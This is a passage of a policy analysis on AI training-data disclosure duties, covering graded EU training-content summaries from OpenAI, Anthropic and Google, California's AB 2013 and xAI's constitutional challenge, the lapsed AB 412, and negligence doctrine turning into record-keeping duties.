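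Maynard, writing in mid-2026, thought most summaries were missing because older models have until 2027. That explains some of the gaps, but not all. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, after the duty had begun, and the AI Accountability Lab found no summary for it (*Claude Opus 4.5*). Anthropic has published one for nearly every model from Opus 4.7 onwards. It seems to have started when enforcement was close and not to have gone back to write summaries for earlier models.

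AI Accountability Lab also had to decide what counts as a separate model. Its *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026) notes that OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for its siblings, Sol and Terra. If OpenAI built Sol from Luna, one summary might be enough. The lab counted Sol separately, partly because it considers both models advanced enough to carry systemic risk. This is a weak reason, since every general-purpose model needs a summary whether or not it carries systemic risk. Whether Sol needs its own summary depends on how much the training of the two models differed, which outsiders can't see.

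### What the companies wrote

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, both follow the template's sections. To help explain the grades, the table shows their answers to six of the template's questions.

| Question | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Large public datasets | "text from Common Crawl" | Common Crawl, and unnamed datasets on "platforms like GitHub and HuggingFace" |
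| Most relevant domains crawled | Kinds of site, such as patent repositories and document-sharing services | Kinds of site, and "Top-level domains such as .com, .org, and .net" |
| Commercial licences, yes or no | "Other" | Yes |
| Models that generated synthetic data | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, and unnamed internal and third-party models | Kinds of model, and unreleased Anthropic models |
| Latest date of data collection | "some data collected no later than 6 August 2026" | Some data up to July 2026 |
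| Removal of illegal content | Measures that "may include" filters and classifiers | "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" |

The most serious gap is in the domain field, where neither company named any domain from the required top 10%. A photographer can't learn anything about her own site from ".com", because a very large share of all web addresses end that way. As of August, the lab had found no provider that named the websites it crawled.

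Common Crawl, a public dataset, releases its archive in dated versions, and most providers that use it do not state which ones they used. Someone who finds her site in one version therefore cannot tell whether the provider trained its model on that version. Neither company supplied the dataset link that the template asks for.

Several answers use "may" or "some" where the template asks for a fact. OpenAI ticked "yes" for training on data from its other products, then wrote that it "may use" people's interactions to train its models, including the one the summary covers. Its answer about the latest collection date covers only "some data", so it would be true whatever that date was. Alphabet used to write "may be" in its annual reports in a similar way. The lab found similar wording in Microsoft's summaries, which say the company "may" filter illegal content in a particular way. Open Future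 had predicted that providers would answer the question about illegal content with a sentence on state-of-the-art filtering, and Anthropic's answer is close to that. In August the lab noted that xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material.

OpenAI says its crawling ran from approximately March 2013 to May 2026. But the company was founded in December 2015, and GPTBot, the only crawler it names, is even newer. Either someone else collected the early pages or the dates refer to something other than crawling, and readers have no way to find out which.

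Both companies also altered the form. The yes-or-no question on commercial licences asked for less detail than any other in the template. OpenAI added a third box, "Other", instead of answering yes or no, and explained that its partnerships "may include" access to archives. Anthropic left out a field on other characteristics of the data, but OpenAI kept it.

OpenAI answered the synthetic-data question more fully than Anthropic. It named three of its released models, while Anthropic wrote that "large language models" and other kinds of model had produced the data. OpenAI also explained that specialised internal and third-party models that are not on the market may generate examples for purposes such as coding, reasoning and safety, whereas Anthropic wrote only that some of the data came from its own unreleased models. Neither company described what its unreleased models had trained on, although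 the template calls for this where readers need it.

Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers "the Gemini 3 Pro family of models" in one document and refers readers to the individual model cards for details. The template lets models share a summary if its content would be identical for each. AI Accountability Lab objects that Google trained its models in significantly different ways, and points out that Anthropic and Mistral publish separate summaries for related models, which often show important differences. Google's summary for Gemma 4, its open model, differs only minimally from the one for Gemini 3 Pro, according to the lab's *Gemma 4*.

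The researchers spent a good deal of time finding the documents. OpenAI links its summaries from a help page about the AI Act, and Google from its transparency hub. Maynard had to extract the SmolLM3 summary from the source code of the page that displayed it. No public register exists, so a summary that the lab lists as missing may be on a page nobody has found. Blankvoort and colleagues recommended that the AI Office host all the summaries on one portal, where providers would fill in an online form. The form would also make it harder for providers to add a box or drop a field.

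### The companies' explanations

Blankvoort and colleagues report that when Euractiv asked about the missing summaries in January, Google and OpenAI said they were still working out what the rules required, and Mistral did not respond. That month, the Commission was questioning whether leading firms complied, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*.

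The rules were unclear in places. Soon after the template appeared, MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported confusion about the scope of the 10% domain list. A company could in good faith be unsure whether to list 300,000 domains or only a few. It's harder to explain publishing no list that way, and by September 2026 OpenAI had had more than a year to ask for clarification. Blankvoort and colleagues suspect that the labs were using the year without fines to disclose as little as possible. The dates of the July summaries fit that suspicion, but a company that needed months to trace its data would have finished at about the same time.

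The researchers contacted four providers, but only the Swiss AI Initiative replied before they published. It acknowledged the faults they had found and promised to fix them in its next summary.

### How much weight the grades can bear

The study says it counted the template's optional fields as mandatory to reward providers who volunteer more. This would be unfair to a company that answered only the compulsory questions. In practice the graders seem to have been more lenient, since their marks for the crawled data of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna match the published weights only if the blank optional comments field is left out of the calculation.

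AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's answers on crawled data 24.1% for usefulness, the same mark GPT-5.6 Luna received. Five questions applied, with a total weight of 83, and Anthropic scored 20. Two of the questions, worth 50, concern whether readers can open and understand the domain list. With a complete and readable list, Anthropic would have scored 70, or 84%. The lab acknowledges that the weights are its researchers' own judgment, and they affect this score considerably. If all five questions had counted equally, Anthropic would have scored two out of five, or 40%. The missing list lowers the mark under either weighting.

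Small differences between grades mean little. Gemma 4 scored 59.5% for transparency in August, half a point below a C+, and had a C+ by December. One researcher scored each of the first five documents and the other checked the scores, so they did not grade independently. These limitations are too small to explain the gap between an A+ and a D+.

A more important limit is that the graders assumed each answer was accurate unless something in the summary contradicted it. Claude Opus 5 received 100% for correctness on its private datasets, user data and synthetic data because nothing in the document gave the graders reason to doubt it. A company could invent a plausible list of datasets and receive an A. Outsiders cannot test a training set the way food inspectors can test a box of cookies in a laboratory.

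A low grade does not show that a provider broke the law. The lab treats a poor summary as "potentially in breach", and some of its questions go beyond the template, such as whether the provider volunteered the addresses of individual works. Only the Commission and the courts can decide whether a summary is "sufficiently detailed". The empty domain field is a much stronger basis for a complaint than a D+, because the template explicitly requires a list of domains.

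The graders also have their own views on disclosure. Mozilla paid for the study, and Gahntz had helped write the more demanding blueprint of 2024. A contributor to that blueprint praised it in Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency*, and Hugging Face's model is among those with good grades. Readers who distrust the scores can check the domain field in the summaries.

### What a rightsholder can do with a summary

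The researchers acknowledge as a limitation that they did not test the summaries with rightsholders, so their "usefulness" score is an estimate of what a publisher or author could do with a summary.

Some of the answers are useful. OpenAI names GPTBot and Anthropic names ClaudeBot, so a publisher knows which crawlers to refuse in the file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid. As of August, Mistral had still not named its crawler, so publishers could not single it out. Maynard points out that the yes-or-no answers on user data are also informative, because companies rarely advertise that they use it. The size ranges are much less informative, since SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model that is tiny by current standards, falls in the same top range for text as GPT-5.5.

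A publisher that blocks a crawler protects only what it publishes from then on. To enforce its rights over past copying, it has to show that a company used its work, and the large developers' summaries provide almost no evidence of that. A case before the Court of Justice shows how this lack of evidence can hurt a publisher. Like Company, a publisher, sued Google in Hungary over the Gemini chatbot's use of its articles, and the Hungarian court asked, among other things, whether training on such articles infringes copyright. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the Court to treat the training questions as hypothetical because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles. An Advocate General's opinion does not bind the judges. Google's summary came out long after the case began, and a Hungarian publisher might not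 have made the top 10% anyway. Still, a publisher on such a list would have had some evidence to show the court.

The template at least made the gaps easy to find. Critics of the old model cards could only complain that a paragraph was vague, but anyone can now see that the field for domain names contains none. An official can check this without looking at any training data. The AI Office is investigating the summaries, according to the lab. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that many of the office's August requests to developers were about copyright.

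Checking becomes harder once companies supply the lists. A list of 300,000 domains looks much the same whether or not the provider has removed the domains whose owners are most likely to sue. To find out, the AI Office would have to compare the list with the provider's crawl records, which it can demand but the lab in Dublin cannot.

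## "High-level summary": California's training-data law and the courts' limits on disclosure

California passed its training-data law, AB 2013, while the European Commission was drafting its form. Since 1 January 2026, the law has required developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites. The summary must cover twelve items, but the law provides no form and sets no layout, length or level of detail. xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, has sued to stop the state from enforcing the law, and the case may decide how much any American state can require AI developers to publish.

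### Twelve items and no form

The bill at first required a "description of each dataset". The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup says legislators softened this to "high-level summary", and it reads the change as an admission that a developer's choice of datasets may itself be proprietary. The firm still doubts that a single summary of all the data satisfies the law, because a list of sources alone doesn't show who owned or supplied which dataset.

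*California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, reproduces the law's current text. Six of the twelve items required in the summary begin with "whether", such as whether the datasets include copyrighted material or personal information. Two require dates, and one requires the number of "data points", which may be given in general ranges. The other three require descriptions of the datasets' sources or owners, the types of data, and how the data serves the system's purpose.

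The statute doesn't define "data point". The mid-sized provider from the earlier examples trained on 12 trillion tokens. If its documents average 1,000 tokens each, it has 12 billion documents, so it could truthfully report either trillions or billions of data points.

The law applies to free and paid systems released since 1 January 2022, except those for security, flying aircraft or national defence. It has no exemption for small firms or open models, so a three-person company that fine-tunes somebody else's model for a public chatbot must give the same twelve answers as Google. It is unclear whether those answers must cover the original model's data, because the duty concerns data "used by the developer", but the summary must describe the datasets "used in the development of" the system.

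AB 2013 contains no penalty. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that an Assembly committee expected the state to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, and that the state's Justice Department has asked for money from that law's fund to do this. The Attorney General can seek up to $2,500 per violation under that law. Private plaintiffs can use it only if they have lost money or property, so a photographer would probably have no case over a training-data summary that lacks detail.

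The statute does not assign any agency to write a template, and the Attorney General had published no guidance when it took effect, so law firms provided their own. Weil's *AI Transparency Data Disclosures* (2025) offered companies a questionnaire and a draft disclosure as starting points. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) observed that many developers seemed to be waiting for the largest ones to publish first and would probably copy them.

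### What OpenAI and Anthropic wrote

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in five paragraphs and fewer than 300 words. Anthropic's document is longer and addresses the items one by one. Goodwin compared the two in January 2026, and Tyler Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, later checked Anthropic's answers against the statute. The table's entries for Anthropic draw on both analyses.

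| Item in the statute | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Public data, data from partners, users, trainers and researchers, and synthetic data | Public internet data collected by a web crawler, and data from third parties, labelling services, consenting users and internal work |
| Number of data points | "trillions of tokens" | "billions of tokens" |
| Types of data | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content | Text, images, human preferences, and safety and adversarial data |
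| Whether protected by copyright, trademark or patent | Some "may be protected by copyright", some is in the public domain | Some may be, some is in the public domain |
| Whether bought or licensed | "data that we partner with third parties to access" | Commercial arrangements with third parties |
| Whether it includes personal information | "may include" | Present "incidentally" in internet data |
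| Whether it includes aggregate consumer information | "may include" | May include it, if the internet or acquired data does |
| Whether cleaned or modified, and why | "a variety of techniques", for performance and accuracy | Tools that obscure sensitive data, where appropriate |
| Period of collection | From about 2018, and continuing | Varies by model, with a reference to the system cards |
| Date of first use | 2021 | None |
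| Whether it uses synthetic data | Yes | Yes |

On the remaining item, how the data serves the system's purpose, OpenAI wrote that the data helps its systems "better understand human language and the world", which would be true of almost any dataset.

The companies answered several of the "whether" questions with "may", much as they later did in their EU summaries. Both had good reason to know the answer on copyright, since authors were already suing them over it. Johnston also checked the system cards that Anthropic referred to and found that the one for Claude Opus 4.7, then its newest public model, gave no collection period. He concluded that Anthropic's document falls short of the statute's minimum, though he thought it might still be the best of its kind. AI-detection software classed the whole text as machine-written, which suggests that little effort went into it but doesn't show whether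 it is accurate.

Some of these answers can be checked against the EU summaries that both companies published later in 2026. Anthropic ticked "more than 10 trillion tokens" for Claude Opus 5. "Billions" is literally true of that amount, since 10 trillion is 10,000 billion, but no reader would guess it. Johnston had noticed that the California text left out the printed books that Anthropic bought and scanned, and the EU summary does mention "acquired physical texts". He also suspected that the company had omitted audio data, because Claude has a voice mode. The EU summary contradicts this, at least for Opus 5. It marks audio as not applicable and lists speech-to-text models as a source of some of the synthetic data.

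OpenAI's dates don't match either. It told Californians that it began collecting data in about 2018, but its EU summary for GPT-6 Astra says its crawling began in March 2013. It also gave Californians 2021 as the year it first used the data, which is odd because it published GPT-3 in 2020. The California answer may cover only systems released since 2022, the ones the law applies to, but OpenAI doesn't say so.

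### One fact, two answers

The item on "sources or owners" best shows what California lost by not having a form. Its wording demands more than the EU template in one respect. A developer that licensed a newspaper's archive would seem to have to name the archive or the newspaper, whereas the EU template needs only a tick for "yes".

In practice, OpenAI disclosed less in California than in the EU. Its California summary names no datasets, crawlers, partners or websites. Its EU summary names one dataset, a crawler and some of the models used to generate its synthetic data. OpenAI also explains there that it filters out websites using a US government list of notorious markets for piracy, which a rightsholder might want to know. But neither company's EU summary lists the domains that the template requires.

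The template probably explains part of the difference. A field headed "crawler name(s)" is awkward to fill with a description, while a general duty to summarise sources leaves room for one. But the EU summaries also appeared just before and after the Commission gained the power to fine providers, and nobody has yet faced a penalty in California. Two examples are too few to separate the effect of the template from that of the power to fine.

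xAI argued that AB 2013 leaves developers guessing on exactly this item. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*, its complaint asks whether "the Internet" is enough as a source, or whether a developer must list "state and federal court websites" or the Library of Congress.

### Trade secrets as property

xAI, now part of SpaceX, sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would block enforcement against the company while the case went on. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) claims that AB 2013 takes its property, compels it to speak, and is too vague to follow.

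The property claim rests on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without just compensation. Information can be a trade secret if it is valuable because competitors don't have it and its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. xAI says its choice of data sources qualifies, since a model trained on data that rivals lack can answer in ways theirs can't. It argues that consumers care how a model performs and that only competitors would study a list of its sources.

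The U.S. Supreme Court accepted in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. Publishing the test data that Monsanto had given pesticide regulators could be a taking if the company submitted it while the law promised secrecy, but not if it did so after Congress changed the terms, because it then knew what it was agreeing to. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, Institute for Law & AI, 2026) points out that AB 2013 covers models released before its enactment, which helps xAI. The first version of Grok came out in late 2023, and the governor signed the bill in September 2024.

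The precedent that looks most like this case is *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which the federal appeals court in Boston struck down the disclosure provisions of a 1996 Massachusetts law as a taking. The law required tobacco companies to give the state the ingredients of each brand, in order of weight, and allowed officials to publish them if that might improve public health. The companies already gave the federal government a combined list of additives, which didn't reveal what was in any particular brand. The lead opinion stressed that a brand's recipe loses its value as a secret once it is public, and that the state could not offer permission to go on selling a legal product in exchange for the recipe.

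*Philip Morris* doesn't bind courts in California, and the tobacco companies could say exactly what they stood to lose, because a list of Marlboro's ingredients in order of weight is specific. A high-level summary of "the sources or owners of the datasets" could be a list of five hundred licensors or just the word "internet". OpenAI's single summary for all its systems resembles the combined list of additives, which the tobacco companies had been willing to supply.

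Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction on 4 March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, he found that xAI could sue because the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against it, but that its trade-secret claim was too abstract. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes his finding that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", but an injunction requires a likelihood.

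A company in xAI's position has to describe a secret to prove that it has one, but courts can let it file the details under seal. xAI's own publications are a harder problem for its claim. It has published a California summary that names broad groups of data and two summaries under the longer EU template. Unless the state demands more than xAI has already put on its website, it is hard to see which secret the law has taken.

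### Compelled speech

The First Amendment also limits a government's power to make people say things. How much it limits disclosure laws depends on the test a court applies. The appeal judges in xAI's case have three to choose from, and their choice may matter more than whether xAI wins.

| Test | What the state must show | Who supports it here |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest, and a law closely fitted to it | xAI |
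| Intermediate scrutiny | A substantial interest that the law directly advances, without going much further than needed | Judge Bernal applied it |
| The *Zauderer* test | A reasonable connection to a legitimate interest, for factual and uncontroversial disclosures that are not unduly burdensome | California and its supporters |

Philip Zauderer, a lawyer, advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device that they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but he didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require that disclosure, reasoning that an advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding plain facts about the terms of his services. This decision easily justifies most product labeling requirements.

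The Supreme Court limited the reach of *Zauderer* in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres that opposed abortion to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court held that *Zauderer* did not cover the notice, because it concerned the state's services rather than the centres' own and because abortion was a controversial subject. It added that it did not question the legality of purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

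Another limit came from a suit by X Corp., Elon Musk's social network, against AB 587, a California law that required large platforms to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that X was likely to succeed in challenging those reporting requirements (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2024; the Chamber had backed X). The judges applied strict scrutiny because the reports would have revealed a platform's opinions on contested subjects as well as facts about its service.

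xAI wants the court to treat AB 2013 in the same way. It argues that the law's exemptions favour some kinds of content and that legislators were partly concerned with bias in AI, which is politically divisive. Sokhansanj considers this weak, because nothing in the twelve items requires a developer to report on bias. Asking where data came from is a long way from asking a platform to define extremism. The item on how the datasets further a system's purpose comes closest to compelling an opinion, and OpenAI's answer shows how painlessly a company can satisfy it.

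Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed in support of California by the nonprofit and a coalition of 28 scholars and groups, calls the law "the functional equivalent of an ingredient label". It cites *PhRMA v. Stolfi*, a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision that treated the price reports Oregon requires from drug makers as commercial speech. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually sues governments on behalf of speakers, also supports California. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues for a relaxed First Amendment test because accurate product information serves the same public that the amendment protects.

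The comparison to ingredient labels is legally sound, but it makes the summaries seem more informative than they are. An ingredient list names specific contents, such as flour, sugar and palm oil, while the summaries from January 2026 describe training data only in very general terms.

The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026 and had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand such information would end. Bernal has paused the proceedings in his own court until the appeal is over, and the duty to publish remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether xAI should have temporary relief, but the judges may have to choose a legal test to decide it. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that one such test, strict scrutiny, would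 also endanger other disclosure laws, including California's frontier-safety law.

### Vague or too detailed

xAI's third claim is that the law is too vague. Due process requires a law to tell people what it expects of them and to leave officials some limit on whom they punish. Courts are usually more tolerant of vague wording in business regulation than in criminal law, partly because companies can take advice and ask the regulator. xAI argues for a stricter approach because speech is involved, and says that the uncertainty forces developers to disclose too much in order to be safe.

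The summaries so far show the opposite. OpenAI faced an uncertain standard and no fines, and its summary is five paragraphs long. A developer might over-disclose if it feared the Attorney General, but it has no reason to if it expects him to do nothing.

The vagueness and secrecy claims are also in tension, as Mondaq indirectly shows. Both depend on how much detail "high-level" requires, which nobody has specified. Suppose the Attorney General announced that developers must name every licensor and every website above a certain size. Developers would then know what to write, and the vagueness claim would be very weak. But xAI could point to a specific list that its rivals would like to read, which is what Bernal found missing. *Philip Morris* would start to look relevant, and the burden on speech would be heavier.

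If he announced instead that OpenAI's summary is good enough, that would also cure the vagueness. Sokhansanj expects that it would greatly weaken the trade-secret claim too, since anyone can write five general paragraphs without revealing a secret. But the state would then have trouble justifying the requirement. Under intermediate scrutiny, a disclosure must directly advance the state's interest, which California says is to help people compare AI systems and judge their biases. A summary that would fit any large developer equally well doesn't help them do that.

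Staying silent may therefore be the Attorney General's best position in court, at least for now, because it keeps xAI from proving what it would lose. But it also makes the summaries less useful to readers, because developers respond by disclosing as little as they can defend.

A precise disclosure rule can still survive a court challenge if it is precise about the right things. The EU template asks detailed questions but requires companies to reveal fairly little. California's statute asks broad questions and gives no instructions for answering them. It also has no trade-secret provision, as Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* notes, so a company with a genuine secret can only sue or answer evasively. The state's frontier-safety law, by contrast, lets developers redact trade secrets.

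### Showing the secret to a judge

European law handles the conflict differently, as the Court of Justice explained on 27 February 2025 in a case about a phone contract. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the customer had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. EU data protection law entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet provided very little and said the rest was a trade secret.

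"Meaningful" is as broad as "high-level", and the Court interpreted it by asking what the customer needed the information for. Customers must be able to understand the decision well enough to challenge it, so the company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that shows which personal data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, a company could tell an applicant that an extra €300 of monthly income would have led to approval, which gives the applicant something to act on without disclosing the scoring model.

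On secrecy, the Court required the company to give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the customer's rights against the company's and decides how much the customer may see. The Court also held that EU law does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would endanger a business secret.

The judgment is about a person's right to an explanation of a decision about them, so it doesn't directly govern public summaries of training data. Still, its approach avoids the choice AB 2013 forces between publishing a secret and saying nothing useful, and it requires the company to prove to someone that it has a secret, which xAI has so far not done. But the process can be slow. This customer's simple question about a €10 contract went through the Austrian data protection authority, two administrative courts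 and the Court of Justice, which would discourage a photographer who wants to know about 10,000 pictures.

### A list of every work

California also considered a duty far more detailed than either the EU template or AB 2013. AB 412, which Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in February 2025, would have made developers document the copyrighted works in their training data and, when copyright owners asked, tell them which of their works it included. Creators' organisations, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, supported the bill.

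They argued, much as rightsholders did for the EU summary, that without such a duty an illustrator would have to bring a federal lawsuit to learn whether she had grounds for one. An early version of the bill, California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), would have let a copyright owner who got no answer sue for $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever was greater, plus legal fees. The $1,000 is about a third of the roughly $3,000 per book that Anthropic agreed to pay in its settlement with authors.

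The bill left little room for a vagueness complaint, because whether a developer used a particular picture is a definite question. It also posed less risk to trade secrets than it first appears, because a developer would have answered each owner only about that owner's works, without publishing a list for competitors. Some information would still leak, since a stock-photo agency with 100 million images, or a rival developer with a large catalogue, could learn a good deal about a dataset from one request. The speech objection would also be weaker than in xAI's case, because each answer is a bare fact about a single work.

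The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, opposed the bill, arguing mainly that nobody could comply with it. Copyright arises automatically when someone writes or draws something, so no complete register of copyrighted works exists, and developers can't reliably match an image or a song to the official records of registered ones. The EFF feared that large companies would absorb the cost or buy licences while small developers gave up, leaving the market to the companies the bill's supporters most distrusted. It also argued that copyright is federal law and that the courts were already deciding whether training on protected works is lawful.

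Matching is a serious problem. If a developer compared 2 billion images with registered works and its program linked one in every 10,000 to the wrong owner, it would produce 200,000 false matches. The developer could avoid some of these errors by waiting for an owner to submit a picture and searching for that picture alone, which is much easier than identifying everything in advance. Crops, edits and low-resolution copies would still cause errors, and a developer that had deleted its original data couldn't search at all. The EFF's point about small firms is stronger, because building such a search tool doesn't cost less for a smaller company.

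Legislators had amended *Assembly Bill No. 412* (California Legislature, 2025) four times by 21 April 2025, but the EFF maintained that the changes didn't fix it. The bill stalled in the state Senate in July 2025, when Bauer-Kahan postponed it to the second year of the two-year session. The session closed on 31 August 2026, and bills that had not passed by then lapsed. An illustrator in California still has to work with AB 2013, and Popular AI advises her to look in the summaries for a dataset and a collection period to check against her own work. OpenAI's summary lists "publicly available data" from about 2018 to the present.

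## "Reasonable care": how a duty of conduct becomes a duty to keep records

"Reasonable care" describes conduct, whereas "sufficiently detailed" and "high-level" describe documents and so naturally lead to paperwork. A company could take reasonable care without writing anything down, but American regulators and legislators have repeatedly turned the duty into a list of records to keep.

The phrase "reasonable care" comes from the law of negligence, which makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness. It means the care that a sensible person would take in the same circumstances. An injured person must show that the defendant took less care than that and that this caused the injury. A company that took reasonable care therefore owes nothing in negligence, even if it harmed someone.

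### How much care is reasonable

Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge in New York, set out the best-known test of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge carrying flour broke loose in New York harbour and struck a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the barge. The man in charge of the barge had been ashore for 21 hours, so nobody noticed the leak and it sank. Hand compared the burden of keeping someone on board, *B*, with the probability that the barge would break away, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. An owner who leaves out a precaution is negligent if *B* < *PL*.

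Suppose an AI developer can run a $200,000 test before releasing a model, and the test would cut the chance of a $50 million harm by one percentage point. The expected saving is $500,000 (0.01 × $50 million), more than the test costs, so reasonable care requires it. A second $200,000 test that cuts the chance by another 0.3 points has an expected saving of only $150,000, so the developer may skip it. At these figures, a test has to cut the risk by at least 0.4 points to be worth its price.

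The developer knows roughly what the test costs. The other inputs are much harder to estimate. Software that ranks job applicants makes thousands of recommendations a month, so its vendor can count how often it recommends men and women, but there is no such record for rare disasters. A test also reduces risk only if it finds a problem that the company then fixes, so its value depends on decisions nobody has made yet. And people disagree about what some harms are worth in dollars. If one expert thinks the test removes one percentage point of risk and another thinks it removes a tenth of a point, the test is worth either $500,000 or $50,000, and that difference can decide whether the law requires it. Hand conceded in a later case that, of his factors, only the cost of care could ever be quantified, and often not even that.

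A court that can't do the arithmetic may look at what other companies do. Hand considered that kind of evidence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey in March 1928. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their masters missed the storm warnings that the government broadcast twice a day. Most tug owners didn't supply receivers, but Hand still held that the tugs were unseaworthy without them, because a whole trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but a judge can still find that everyone was careless. An AI developer that runs the same tests as its competitors therefore has a good argument that it took reasonable care, but a court could still find it negligent, especially if a better test was available at low cost.

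### The file

In a lawsuit, a court judges a decision that the developer made years earlier. By then the engineers may have left and the developer may have replaced the model. If it kept its test results and a note of why it released the model, it can show what it knew at the time and how it weighed the risk. Without those records, it has to rely on people's memories.

A plaintiff can also use the same file against the company. Suppose a memo estimates that a $200,000 test would reduce the risk of a $50 million harm by one percentage point, and records that the company skipped the test. The plaintiff can cite the company's own figures to show that the test would have cost less than the $500,000 in expected harm it would have prevented. Developers thus have reason both to document their care and to keep their doubts out of writing. Legislators can shift the balance by rewarding companies that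 keep records or punishing those that don't.

Records matter even more when a regulator steps in before anyone has been hurt, because officials have no accident to examine and have to judge the company's care largely from what it wrote down.

### Data security: from "unfair" to a written programme

American regulators have more than twenty years of experience turning duties of conduct into record-keeping duties in data security. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, has no general data-security statute to enforce, so it relies on a 1914 law, extended in 1938, that prohibits "unfair" practices.

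Congress deliberately left the meaning of "unfair" for the FTC to develop. In 1964 the FTC settled on three factors, one of which was whether a practice was immoral or unethical. In 1978 it used the doctrine to try to ban all advertising to children, and Congress responded by cutting off its funding for several days. The FTC narrowed the test in a 1980 letter to two senators, and Congress later put the core of that test into the statute. Under the statutory test, which is close to Hand's, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.

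The FTC applied the standard of reasonable care to data security case by case. Companies nearly always settled, and the settlements set out what they had to do. *A New Decade and New Cybersecurity Orders at the FTC* (Milch and Bieler, 2020) traces the pattern to a 2002 order against Microsoft over its Passport login service. Microsoft had to keep a written security programme, "reasonably designed" to protect personal information, with a named employee in charge. It had to assess its risks, choose safeguards to match, and test and adjust them. Every two years an independent professional had to assess the programme. The FTC used much the same terms until 2018. It had brought more than 50 data-security cases by August 2015, according to the law firm Wiley's *Third Circuit Green Lights FTC Data Security Authority* (2015).

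Wyndham, a hotel company, was one of the few companies that fought the FTC. Hackers broke into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009, took the card details of more than 619,000 people and ran up at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had let hotels store card numbers in readable text and that at one hotel the user name and password were both "micros", after the system's developer. Wyndham replied that the FTC had never told companies what security the law required.

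In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, rejected that defence. Wyndham had insisted that no official FTC interpretation existed, so the judges asked only whether it had fair notice of what the statute meant. They thought a company should be able to see that the law required weighing the likelihood and size of the harm against the cost of better security. They accepted that some cases would be close, but said companies were not entitled to a law precise enough to prevent that. After the second attack, at the latest, Wyndham should have known that a court might find its security inadequate.

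The judges also considered which documents had given Wyndham notice. The FTC's 2007 guidebook for businesses recommended firewalls, encryption and strong passwords, though it didn't call any of them compulsory. The FTC's complaints against other companies also helped to give notice, and one from 2006 matched the allegations against Wyndham almost point by point. But the court agreed with Wyndham that the settlements were of little use, because the companies admitted nothing and the terms concerned only their future conduct. Lawyers looking for hints about the law may therefore learn more from the complaints than from the settlements.

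### An order too vague to enforce

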